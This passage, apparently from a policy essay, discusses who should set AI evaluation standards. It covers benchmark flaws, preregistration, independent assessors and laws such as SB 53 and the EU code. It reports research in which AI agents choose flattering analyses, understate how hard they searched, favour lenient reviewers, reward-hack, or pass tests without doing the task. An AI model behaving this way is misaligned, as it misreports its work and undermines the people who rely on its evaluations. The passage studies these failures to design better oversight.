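An agent that analyses data has even more freedom, because it can often choose among many reasonable methods and no hidden test can show which result is right. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same survey data and asked how immigration affects support for the welfare state. They told half of the agents to hold pro-immigration views and the other half anti-immigration views, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and picked one to report.

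The agents with pro-immigration views tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, while the others tended to report that it lowers support. The gap between the groups was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data. Agents also diverged on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

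The two groups got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when the agents chose which analysis to report. At one point, two agents with opposite views found the same small negative effect. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and adjusted for them. Either response is defensible, but the groups also reported different effects after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real effect.

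An AI reviewer read summaries of the 160 reported analyses and found no major error in 137 (86%). Human experts reviewed 40 of the analyses, and a majority approved 31. The reviewers may well have been right about each analysis, but they saw only the one the agent had reported, not the 99 it had left out. Each agent's work cost about $1.68, so someone who wanted a particular answer could run 100 agents for less than $200 and publish the most convenient report.

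In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) measured how far agents choose an analysis because of its result. They used the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less, so an analysis chosen in advance should produce a false positive about 5% of the time.

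In one study, four agents received synthetic data with no real effects and were asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". They reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, about as often as if they had run 15 to 76 independent analyses and picked the best one. Fixing the analysis before the agent sees the data would prevent this, but the agent could then no longer adapt its methods to what it finds.

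Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that keeps this flexibility. They rerun the agent on random parts of the data and count how often it chooses the same analysis. Suppose it chooses that analysis in 30% of all reruns, but in 60% of the reruns where the analysis gives a result at least as strong as the one it reported. The agent is then twice as likely to choose the analysis when the result looks good, so the researchers double the p-value. A reported 0.03 becomes 0.06, which is no longer significant. The correction works only if the agent accurately describes what it did and behaves similarly on smaller amounts of data.

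The agents behaved differently on real data. GPT-6.1-Sol was asked for the most statistically compelling result in a well-known minimum wage study, and it was almost twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. On immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant. So an agent's assurance that it didn't pick its results is weak evidence.

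#### Two case studies without reward hacking

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days for each and $3,000 to run the model, and asked original authors to grade the papers it wrote. The graders rejected both of its papers. But the researchers read the agents' logs and code and found no significant reward hacking (getting a good score in a way the evaluator didn't intend). The agents had started with exciting claims and dropped them when the experiments failed.

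Kirgis and colleagues looked for hidden or misrepresented experiments and data, and that definition probably explains much of the difference. It would also clear many of the agents in the immigration study, since an agent can choose one sound analysis out of 100 without lying. Some of Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators thought that settling on a negative result too early was similar to reward hacking, and one of the graders, David Africa, wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices".

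The tasks also differed. An agent can try 100 statistical models on a survey within minutes, but experiments that train AI models take hours, so an agent has fewer chances to find a flattering result. The agents in the case studies also received repeated criticism from AI reviewers, and nobody had given them an opinion to defend. With only two papers, we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

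Even these agents gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. The researchers had told them to consult several AI reviewing tools. One recommended accepting early drafts, while the others were much more critical. Both agents cited the lenient verdict in their final reports.

### Agreeing on the evidence before the agent starts

Sion and April propose a verification contract, a document that states what someone must show before the software can be released. A human approves it before the agent writes any code, so the agent can't change what counts as enough evidence to suit what it has built.

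In one example, users of a program may read only their own documents. The contract turns this requirement into claims that a test could disprove, such as that no search or export by one user ever returns another user's document. It also specifies the required evidence, including tests that catch every fault planted in the permission-checking code. It lists open questions, such as whether an administrator may read everything, so that the agent doesn't quietly decide them itself.

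A second agent, the verifier, then writes tests from the written requirements before it sees the code. It shows the builder examples of failures but not the tests, and it doesn't repair anything. Its final report lists what it verified, what failed and what it couldn't check. A human decides whether to release the software.

Sion and April tested whether a separate verifier writes better tests than the builder, but they did not test the contract itself. They used 46 faults planted in three small programs. The builder's own tests caught 85% of the faults. Tests written by the same model in a new session, without access to the builder's conversation or tests, caught 95%. Tests from another company's model also caught 85%, but one pair of models can't show whether using a different company's model helps in general.

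In this experiment, the builder's code was correct in all 15 runs, but its tests didn't cover some of that correct behavior, so a later change could have broken it unnoticed. Because the code had no faults, the experiment can't show how often a verifier would stop faulty software.

The study does show that the best-performing verifier would have blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs if every failed test had blocked a release. Six of these false alarms occurred because the researchers' own software ran some tests incorrectly, and fixing it reduced the number to eight. In one run, the builder had worked out what was wrong and refused to change its code. This is a good argument for letting the evaluated party dispute a result, as long as someone else rules on the dispute.

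The proposal depends on human approval, which remains untested. An agent may draft the contract, and a busy manager may sign it without noticing that an important requirement is missing, in which case an agent has still chosen the standard.

### Developers' own models as raters

AI developers also use their models to rate work on a much larger scale. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so the company supplied both the AI that did the work and the AI that rated it. It also decided what counts as leading a piece of work. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic had earlier cited Claude's rising success in open-ended coding sessions, also judged by a model, as evidence that AI was beginning to improve itself.

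People would need a very long time to read that much work, so using a model is understandable, but models may rate it generously. Sion and April cite research in which models favoured their own output, and in Kirgis and colleagues' case studies, the agents' AI reviewer mostly returned a "Weak Reject" for papers that the human experts rejected outright.

A constant error rate would not explain Anthropic's increase. If the rater had wrongly credited Claude with 5% of the work that people led, the February figure would have been about 5% or more, but it was less than 1%. This reasoning holds only if the same model rated both months under the same instructions. The error rate could also have grown as more projects mixed human and AI work, because it is harder to tell who led those projects.

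A good way to check an AI rater is to have people rate a random sample without seeing its answers. Tencent did this in Wang and colleagues' study. Its developers built the benchmark, entered their own model, Hunyuan 4 Preview, which came third, and also used it as one of three raters. Hidden tests determined whether the code worked, but the raters judged how each self-test had ended and whether an agent had noticed its earlier mistakes. Hunyuan scored best on noticing mistakes. One of the researchers rated 180 stages without seeing the raters' answers and agreed with them 89% to 97% of the time on most questions. This is reassuring, although the researcher also worked for Tencent.

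## Deciding whether an outside standard is needed

An outside standard takes time and money to write, and many evaluations don't need one. The five questions below help to decide which do. They are new, drawn from the cases above, and nobody has tested them as a procedure. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) contains an earlier framework for regulators deciding how specific a safety requirement should be and who should specify it.

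1. Who bears the harm if the verdict is wrong? If it is the evaluated party, or people who can check the product and refuse it, they can settle the standard between themselves. If it is anyone else, go on. Patients with metal hips suffered the harm but had no say in who assessed the implants.
2. How far could the choice move the verdict? Work out the verdict again with each setting that a fair-minded critic might have chosen. If it never changes, publishing the calculation is enough. If it does, whoever picks the setting can pick the verdict. Boeing's rating of an MCAS failure as "major", not "catastrophic", allowed failures 10,000 times as often.
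3. Would an error show quickly, and would people trace it to whoever chose the standard? An error shows quickly enough if others can stop most of the harm. The maker can then judge its own product and an authority can correct mistakes later, as happens with American cars. Otherwise someone else has to check before release.
4. Does the evaluated party gain from a pass? If not, its mistakes are probably honest and a second opinion may catch them. If it does, someone else should set the parts that can change the verdict. German banks underestimated defaults on the loans where a low estimate saved them capital, but not on the others.
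5. Can anyone else write a standard worth having? If so, use it, as toymakers use the pull test for a teddy bear's eye. If not, use one of the middle options below and set a date to look again. The FAA's assumption that pilots react within four seconds shows that an outside standard can also be wrong.

Outsiders may need to set some parts of a standard but not others. If only the pass mark could change the verdict, they need to set only that. When errors show up quickly, that is a better reason to let makers judge their own work than to let them write the rules. American carmakers, for example, certify their own cars against tests that the regulator wrote.

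### The case for letting developers choose

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, argues in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that a government could make things worse by writing safeguards for advanced AI into law before anyone knows which ones work best. California's law on safety frameworks prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Critics see this as a gap, but Ball thinks it is partly a strength.

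Ball doubts that officials could design effective standards for AI developers, and thinks trying would probably reduce safety. Better AI will also change what standards can achieve and what people want from them. A poor rule might be hard to remove, and Ball told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that his big concern was locking in a bad arrangement. For now, he thinks trusting the developers is the best available option.

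Ball wants private experts to verify that developers do what they promise. He compares the present situation to a law that makes Walmart publish its accounts but requires no auditor. The verification he proposes would mainly be a compliance audit, so it could miss that a promise was too weak.

Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but objects to letting companies write the standards they must meet. A private non-profit with technical expertise writes American accounting rules, and a federal regulator oversees it. Ball praises this arrangement. So even if technologists should write the standards, as Ball expects, they needn't work for the company being evaluated.

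Developers know more about their own models than outsiders do, which is a good reason to let them help design the test setup. But outsiders can also write detailed criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, adapted mostly from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median score was 18%. A low score could mean that a framework is weak or that the criteria suit AI poorly. The researchers published their reasons for every score, so a developer can say which criteria it rejects and why.

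A harder problem is that Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of the most capable models. An outsider asked to set a precise limit today would largely be guessing. The developer is largely guessing too, and it still has to decide whether to release the model. This uncertainty is a reason to make a standard easy to revise, but it isn't a reason to prefer the developer's guess, because the developer profits if the model passes.

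Outsiders also don't need to set one exact limit. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Operators must reduce risks between these two levels as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI regulator could similarly rule out the worst cases and leave a wide middle range open to argument.

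### When a fixed test wears out

A pinned standard stops a developer from changing the test after a bad result, but it can keep a test in use after the test has stopped working. This happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. A model reads a description of a fault in an open-source program and tries to fix it, and it succeeds if the fix passes tests from the original project. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having experts check 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping those that seemed fair.

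In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. According to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers had re-examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features that it didn't specify.

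Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could fairly solve any of them, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. OpenAI then checked one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could recite the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. A higher score could therefore mean better programming or better recall.

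Even careful outsiders had underestimated how many of the benchmark's problems contained errors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own AI tests, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which stopped being useful even faster. The best score on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Outsiders had also found problems. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*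 audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the problems unsolvable. The benchmark's maintainers did not reply when told of this.

Broken tasks in a test of dangerous abilities can hide those abilities. Suppose a framework calls for stronger safeguards when a model solves more than 75% of a set of hacking tasks, but 30% of the tasks reject every correct solution. No model can score above 70% by solving tasks correctly, so even a model that excels at hacking would stay below the threshold.

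Legal thresholds can also become outdated. Some laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that this threshold excluded DeepSeek's latest models, although US government tests had found them much easier to hijack than similar American ones. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that thresholds written before reasoning models arrived failed to cover these models, which get much of their ability from later stages of training.

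All this is a strong argument against keeping any test for years, but a weaker one for letting developers choose their own standards, because OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified itself and that test also became unreliable. The important choice is who may retire a test. OpenAI published its evidence, so others could check its reasons. But a developer that can drop a test whenever it likes can also drop one it is about to fail. An outside body could keep some tasks secret, replace them on a schedule, and announce in advance what signs of unreliability would make it retire the test early.

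### False comfort and capture

People may trust an official certificate more than a company's own word, so a bad official standard can do more harm than a bad private one. Ball warns that verification could become a box-ticking exercise. Given that risk, it may be better to have no outside standard if the only one available is poor.

Better labelling can reduce the false comfort. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, if an auditor tested a model without internet access, the pass would lapse when the developer connected the model to the web. Developers could attach the same conditions to their own verdicts, but they have less reason than auditors do to let a favourable verdict expire.

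Large companies might also take over the body that sets the standard. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) objects that licensed private verifiers, like credit rating agencies, would depend on fees from the companies they assess, and that their decisions could favor some competitors for reasons that have little to do with technical merit. Ball worries that verifiers might join large developers in lobbying for rules that keep newcomers out.

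The fake hip case supports the warning about fees. But a developer that writes its own standard already has everything it could get by capturing a standard-setter, without having to persuade anyone. A captured body at least has members who can object and decisions that journalists can investigate.

The cost to newcomers is a stronger objection to an outside standard, because self-chosen standards largely avoid that cost. Ball puts audit fees at under 0.1% of revenue for the average American public company. But a $2 million assessment would take 0.02% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales and 4% at one with $50 million. Lawmakers can limit this burden by asking less of smaller developers, provided size is a reasonable guide to danger.

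Stout would prefer to monitor access to the most dangerous abilities and enforce clear rules against particular kinds of misuse. That could work well alongside safety testing and would leave developers more freedom. Someone would still have to decide which abilities are dangerous enough to monitor, and a developer selling access to them would have a reason to keep the list short.

### Middle options

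Outsiders who know what result they want, but not how to achieve it, can specify the result and let the developer choose the method. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recommends this approach for Britain. For example, a regulator might set a maximum chance that an attacker gets useful help from a model, and let the developer choose between safer training, filters and identity checks. This suits fields where methods change quickly, but only if outsiders can measure the result. The regulator also has to specify the assumptions behind the measurement, such as how many times an attacker will try.

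A developer could also propose a standard for an outsider to approve. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports a bill under which licensed organisations would judge whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate.

Letting the developer propose a standard for an outsider to approve makes good use of the developer's knowledge, but the outsider may overlook what the proposal leaves out. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to define their own measures and criteria. The outsider also needs to follow up after approving a standard, since banks underestimated their risks using models that German supervisors had approved.

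Who chooses the approver also matters. King argues that competition and the threat of losing a licence would keep approvers rigorous, and also expects developers to avoid slow or expensive ones. The Slovak body also offered speed and a good price to the reporters with the fake hip.

Outsiders can also set a minimum that the developer may exceed, as the output floor does for banks. They need to recognise only what is clearly unacceptable, which is easier than finding the best standard. Developers may treat the minimum as the target, especially if a competitor does, but it is still useful then because they could go lower without it.

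A regulator can combine these options. It could set a minimum standard for security against theft, specify the required outcome for resistance to jailbreaks, and approve each developer's proposed tests for biological risks.

### Three worked cases

The table applies the five questions to an agent's change to a program, a benchmark score in a launch announcement, and a developer's finding that its model falls below a bioweapons threshold. The details are invented.

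| | Routine code change | Benchmark score | Bioweapons finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm? | The user, who can undo the change | Mainly customers, who can try the model | The public |
| Could the choice change the verdict? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would an error show in time and be traced? | Usually | Fairly often | Probably not |
| Does the evaluated party gain from a pass? | Perhaps, if training rewarded apparent success | Yes | Yes |
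| Can anyone else write the standard? | Yes, the user | Yes, independent testers | In part |
| Result | The agent may choose its tests, and the user decides whether to accept the work | The developer may choose, but should disclose the setup | Outsiders set the pass mark and approve the tests in advance |

#### An agent's routine code change

Suppose an agent rearranges a sales report that only the user's staff read, and one change in ten contains a mistake that costs €60 to fix. The expected loss is €6 per change, so it isn't worth spending €40 on independent tests. The agent can choose its own tests, as long as the user looks at the report before accepting it.

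Passing tests are not a substitute for looking at the work, even if someone else wrote the tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and would have rejected many of them.

An outside standard is needed if the agent edits the code that controls which customers can see which invoices. A 1% chance of a leak that would cost €500,000 is an expected loss of €5,000. The customers can't inspect the code, and a leak might go unnoticed for months. Someone other than the agent should write the tests for that change, and the agent should not be able to edit them.

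#### A developer's published benchmark score

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scores 85% on a coding benchmark. The developer's choices about how to run the test could have raised the score considerably, as OpenAI's own setup did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Neutral testers' choices also affect scores. When Epoch AI upgraded its test setup for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, models' scores rose significantly.

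Some choices matter much less. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they don't run reliably on its computers. Its published calculation lets readers see that this could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and probably far less, because models had already solved 11 of the 16 in other tests.

Customers can try the model on their own work, and independent testers can run it under the same setup as its competitors. The developer can therefore publish the score it likes best, provided it describes the setup and says which problems it left out. Buyers comparing models should use the independent score.

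An outside standard is needed when the score determines what safeguards a model gets. OpenAI says that its coding evaluations inform decisions under its Preparedness Framework. In such cases, the developer may gain from a low score, and the people at risk are not customers who can switch to another developer. Outsiders should set the test's setup and pass mark before the developer runs it.

#### A finding below a bioweapons threshold

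A developer promises stronger safeguards if its model more than doubles novices' success rate at a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills to making a biological weapon. It recruits 200 novices. Of the 100 who work without the model, 10 succeed, and of the 100 who work with it, 18 do. The success rate is 1.8 times as high with the model, so the developer announces that the model is below the threshold.

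With so few people, chance could easily have affected the result. A standard 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.9 to 3.7. The model passes if the sufficiency criterion requires only the best estimate to be below 2, but fails if the whole range must be below 2. The result also depends on the time allowed. If novices had a week with the model instead of an afternoon, and 26 succeeded, the best estimate would be 2.6.

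The possible victims are members of the public. California's law counts expert-level help with a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. An attack might come years after the test, and investigators might never learn which model the attacker used. The developer saves money if its model passes the test, and its staff may feel the pressure Karnofsky described to declare that the model lacks the abilities being tested.

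Nobody can yet write a complete standard for this risk. But outsiders can decide how much uncertainty is tolerable and how much time the novices should get, and they can approve the developer's proposed task before the trial starts. The developer should still help choose the prompts and tools.

A much weaker model would not need an outside standard. If it couldn't answer basic biology questions under any reasonable setup, no fair test would put it over the threshold, and the developer could publish its own results. If the developer decides that its model has crossed the threshold, outsiders can usually accept that verdict without having set the test, because it costs the developer money. They would still need to judge whether the stronger safeguards are good enough, because the developer benefits if the safeguards pass.

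## Setting a standard the developer cannot change

Setting an outside standard for an evaluation requires six decisions. They are easiest to make in order, because each one blocks a way of getting around the previous one.

For example, a developer might add safeguards to a model that is good at hacking, meant to stop users from getting help with attacks on water utilities. A regulator would then want to know whether those safeguards are good enough for release.

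### 1. Name who sets the pass mark

The pass mark determines how much risk the public has to accept, so someone who answers to the public should set it. A legislature can set it openly but slowly. A regulator can set it faster and revise it as evidence comes in. A committee of experts may know more than either, though many of its members may work for the companies concerned. The developer can also propose a pass mark for the regulator to accept or reject.

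Suppose the regulator decides that no more than 1 in 100 serious attempts to get past the safeguards may succeed. It also needs a sufficiency criterion, a rule for how much testing is enough, because testers who make 20 attempts and fail every time will report a success rate of zero. Safeguards that let through 14% of attempts would produce that result about one time in 20 (0.86^20 = 5%). To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, testers need to make about 300 attempts and fail every time (0.99^300 = 5%). If the regulator sets only the 1% limit and the developer chooses the number of attempts, the developer keeps most of the power to set the standard.

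This step has failed if nobody can say who chose the number, or if the rule uses a word such as "acceptable" instead of a number and no one outside the company decides what that word means.

### 2. Fix the test before there are results

Scientists can set a standard in advance through preregistration, which means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. Psychologists adopted the practice after many published findings turned out to be unreliable. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes a 2015 project that repeated a large set of studies, 97% of which had originally reported statistically significant results. Only 36% of the repeats did. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, as we would expect if preregistration stops people from picking flattering analyses.

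Vaccaro wants researchers to preregister experiments in which AI agents take the place of human participants. Rerunning an AI experiment with a different prompt takes seconds and costs pennies, far less than recruiting more people. Vaccaro studied anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it, in 2,430 versions of one experiment, which varied the model, the instructions, the questions and the treatment of extreme answers, among other things. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could therefore pick three models that happened to agree and present them as proof that the finding was robust.

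Vaccaro's template is for behavioural research, but a safety test needs many of the same entries. The table adapts them to the water utility test.

| What to fix | Example entry | What the developer could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, with the safeguards customers will get | Test a more cautious version |
| Prompts and tools | The full wording of the instructions and a list of tools | Reword the instructions until the model refuses more often |
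| Budget | 300 attempts of up to eight hours each | Stop after 20 |
| Unusable answers | Testers repeat crashed attempts, and count a cut-off answer as a success if the visible part helps | Discard awkward attempts |
| Scoring | Two named experts, or a named model with its exact scoring prompt | Change the scorer after a bad result |
| Decision rule | One success blocks release until the developer fixes the weakness and passes 300 new attempts | Call the success minor |
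| Trial runs | How many there were and what they found | Present a rehearsed test as a first attempt |

The last entry matters because, as Vaccaro says of prompts, a researcher who tried fifteen before registering one may have picked the one that gave the expected answer, without necessarily having done anything wrong.

The decision rule also has to limit retests. Safeguards with a true failure rate of exactly 1% pass the 300 attempts about 5% of the time. If the developer can take the test up to five times, making only trivial changes in between, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 22%. The regulator should require evidence of a real fix before each retest and publish the number of retests.

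Testers may not want to publish a plan that attackers or the developer could study. They can instead leave a sealed copy with the regulator, or publish a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the document. Changing even a comma would change the hash, so anyone who sees the plan later can check that nobody altered it. But a developer could publish hashes of ten plans and reveal only the one that suited the result, so a public register needs to show how many plans each developer filed.

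Preregistration stops a developer from choosing a test after seeing the result, but the developer can still commit to an easy test months ahead. Preregistration has failed if the final report leaves out a measure that was in the plan, or if the first recorded run is older than the plan. Checking for these failures requires records that testers made at the time. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that without such records and truly independent verification, oversight of AI begins too late.

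### 3. Decide who may change the standard, and when

Some changes to the standard will be necessary, because tests break and new dangers appear. A simple rule is to apply a change only to models whose testing has not begun. A regulator could also let stricter rules take effect at once but require, say, 90 days' public notice for looser ones. Someone outside the company would then have to decide whether a change makes the standard stricter or looser, since developers can describe almost any change as a clarification.

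If a test breaks partway through an evaluation, the safest course is to withhold the verdict until there is a replacement. If that would take too long, the assessor can publish the verdict under both the old rule and the new one, so readers can see whether the new rule changed the verdict.

Fixing the standard also means settling who has the right to interpret it. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, OpenAI left its framework's wording unchanged but decided what the wording meant. A developer that can do that is not held to a fixed standard, however long ago it published the text. A developer that finds a rule unclear should have to ask for a ruling before the test.

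A change to the standard that takes effect between a bad result and a release is an obvious warning sign, and so are frequent waivers. If a regulator grants nine out of ten requests for exceptions, people can no longer learn much from the published rule about what developers have to do.

### 4. Assign the assessor

In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported pollution far more accurately under a system in which factories neither chose nor paid them. A regulator with many qualified assessors can likewise stop developers from choosing or paying them, and assign them at random. With only a few assessors, it can pick the best one for each risk and let the developer object to a conflict of interest or a security problem. These objections need limits, because a developer that can reject four out of five assessors without giving reasons can effectively choose its own.

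The regulator should also write the assessor's contract. If the assessor must negotiate with the developer over how long it can test and what it may publish, it depends on the developer's goodwill even if someone else appointed it.

Random assignment makes lenient assessors easier to spot. When developers choose their assessor, one that passes 95% of models may just attract good ones. If a regulator assigns models at random, each assessor should get a similar mix, so one that passes 95% while the others pass 70% is probably too lenient. This comparison takes dozens of assessments, which AI doesn't yet have. Where developers do choose, the system is failing if strict assessors get less work the following year.

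### 5. Hide some tests and repeat others

Coding agents that could see which tests they failed sometimes passed the tests without doing the task. A developer can similarly train a model to refuse every published attack while leaving it vulnerable to others. The assessor should therefore keep part of the test secret and compare the model's scores on the published and secret parts. If the safeguards stop 99% of the published attacks but only 85% of equally difficult secret ones, the published score is no longer a reliable measure of safety.

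Keeping tests secret is hard because assessors usually reach a model through the developer's own servers, which receive every question. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping records of the questions, or the assessor can run the model on machines it controls, though developers may resist this for fear that the model will be stolen. The easiest solution is to use each secret task once and then publish it.

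A second team should also repeat a random sample of the tests, preferably on the version customers are using a few months after release. AI models give varying answers, so some of the repeated results should differ from the originals. If they always match exactly, the second team may be copying.

### 6. Attach a consequence to failure

A failed test could lead to a public notice, a fine, a release limited to vetted customers or no release at all. One advantage of blocking a release over imposing a fine is that the developer loses more when it expected to make more money.

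Holden Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic is a good reason to set graduated consequences for failing the standard, so that a failure doesn't always mean stopping everything.

The step has failed if a model fails the test and the developer still releases it, unchanged, on the original date. A test that no model ever fails is harder to interpret, because the models may all be safe. One way to find out, borrowed from mutation testing, is to slip in a model with a deliberate weakness. If that model passes too, the test is flawed.

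### How current rules compare

No AI law includes all six steps. The table compares California's SB 53, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (with the European Commission's powers under the AI Act) and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, as introduced in July 2026.

| Step | SB 53 | EU code and AI Act | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | The developer sets it | The developer sets it, within limits | The developer sets it, and a verifier judges the largest developers' safeguards |
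| Test fixed in advance | Not required | Risk tiers, but not the full test plan | Verifiers file their methods when they apply for a licence |
| Changes | By the developer, which must give reasons within 30 days | By the developer, which must tell the Commission | By the developer, which must give reasons within 30 days |
| Assessor | The developer chooses, if it uses one | The developer normally chooses, but the Commission can appoint its own experts | The developer chooses |
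| Repeat tests | Not required | The Commission can run its own evaluation | The government can order one for the largest developers |
| Consequence | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and emergency orders |

#### State laws

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain what thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous abilities, but the developer chooses those thresholds. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish and follow their own frameworks. In its summary of the federal bill, Trahan's office groups an Illinois law, SB 315, with these two as closely related.

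Such laws usefully turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Without SB 53, the Midas Project could have accused OpenAI of breaking its word but not of breaking the law. But a company that risks a fine for breaking its own rules has a reason to write rules that are easy to follow. Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53, which Gallagher found much thinner than its voluntary policy, may be an example.

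A developer has 30 days from the date it changes its framework to explain the change. It could loosen the framework on 1 March, release a model on 2 March that the old version would have blocked, and give its reasons on 31 March. Readers would learn what had happened, but too late to object.

#### The EU code of practice

Under Commitment 4 of the code, signatories set their own criteria for whether a risk is acceptable, within limits. For the main risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, a developer must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The developer must also justify how its criteria keep risk acceptable, leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

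These limits rule out the vaguest standards but still allow lenient ones. A developer could set a measurable tier at a doubling or a fivefold increase in novices' success rate, and would have to defend either choice to the Commission.

How thorough that defence has to be depends on enforcement. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers. It could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. Companies that haven't signed the code still have duties under the AI Act and have to show in another way that they comply. So the Commission can in practice reject a developer's pass mark, although it doesn't set one itself.

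### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is H.R. 9925, which King supports. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. King reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called their earlier draft "net-negative as written" but described this one as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced."

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into tiers. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a report on each new model. A "large" developer must also publish and follow a framework, and a "very large" one must have a licensed verifier judge whether its framework and safeguards are adequate. To count as very large, a company needs more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

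King points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before earning any revenue and still fall outside the top tier. It would also fall outside the middle tier, which requires $50 million in revenue as well as $1 billion in spending, so it would need neither a framework nor an audit. King also objects that the government can raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, even though better methods could produce equally dangerous models with less computing.

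#### The compliance audit

Large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed their frameworks. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The fee rule would ban the kind of success fee that the reporters in the fake hip investigation found at one notified body, but the developer still chooses the auditor.

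The auditor gets unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor doesn't judge the developer's thresholds. The government must write minimum requirements for frameworks, which could rule out the worst thresholds, but the bill doesn't specify how strict those requirements should be.

#### The adequacy assessment

For the largest developers, the verifier assesses whether the rules are good enough. It reports at least every six months and sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before officials see it. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the verifier has seven days to say so. The government can order an extra assessment to reproduce a result. Officials can challenge a redaction in the public version of a report, which nobody could do when Anthropic removed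 METR's evidence.

Each verifier proposes its own methods when it applies for a licence, and the government must find every part of the plan adequate. Under the July version, the developer chooses its verifier, and one verifier could be much stricter than another even if both meet that requirement. For example, one might make 300 attempts to get past a model's safeguards and another might make 50, with both failing the model if any attempt succeeds. Safeguards that let through 2% of attempts would pass the stricter verifier 0.2% of the time and the other 36% of the time.

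King suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that develops tests for advanced AI, could supply shared methods, which would reduce the differences between verifiers.

#### What counts as acceptable

Verifiers must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

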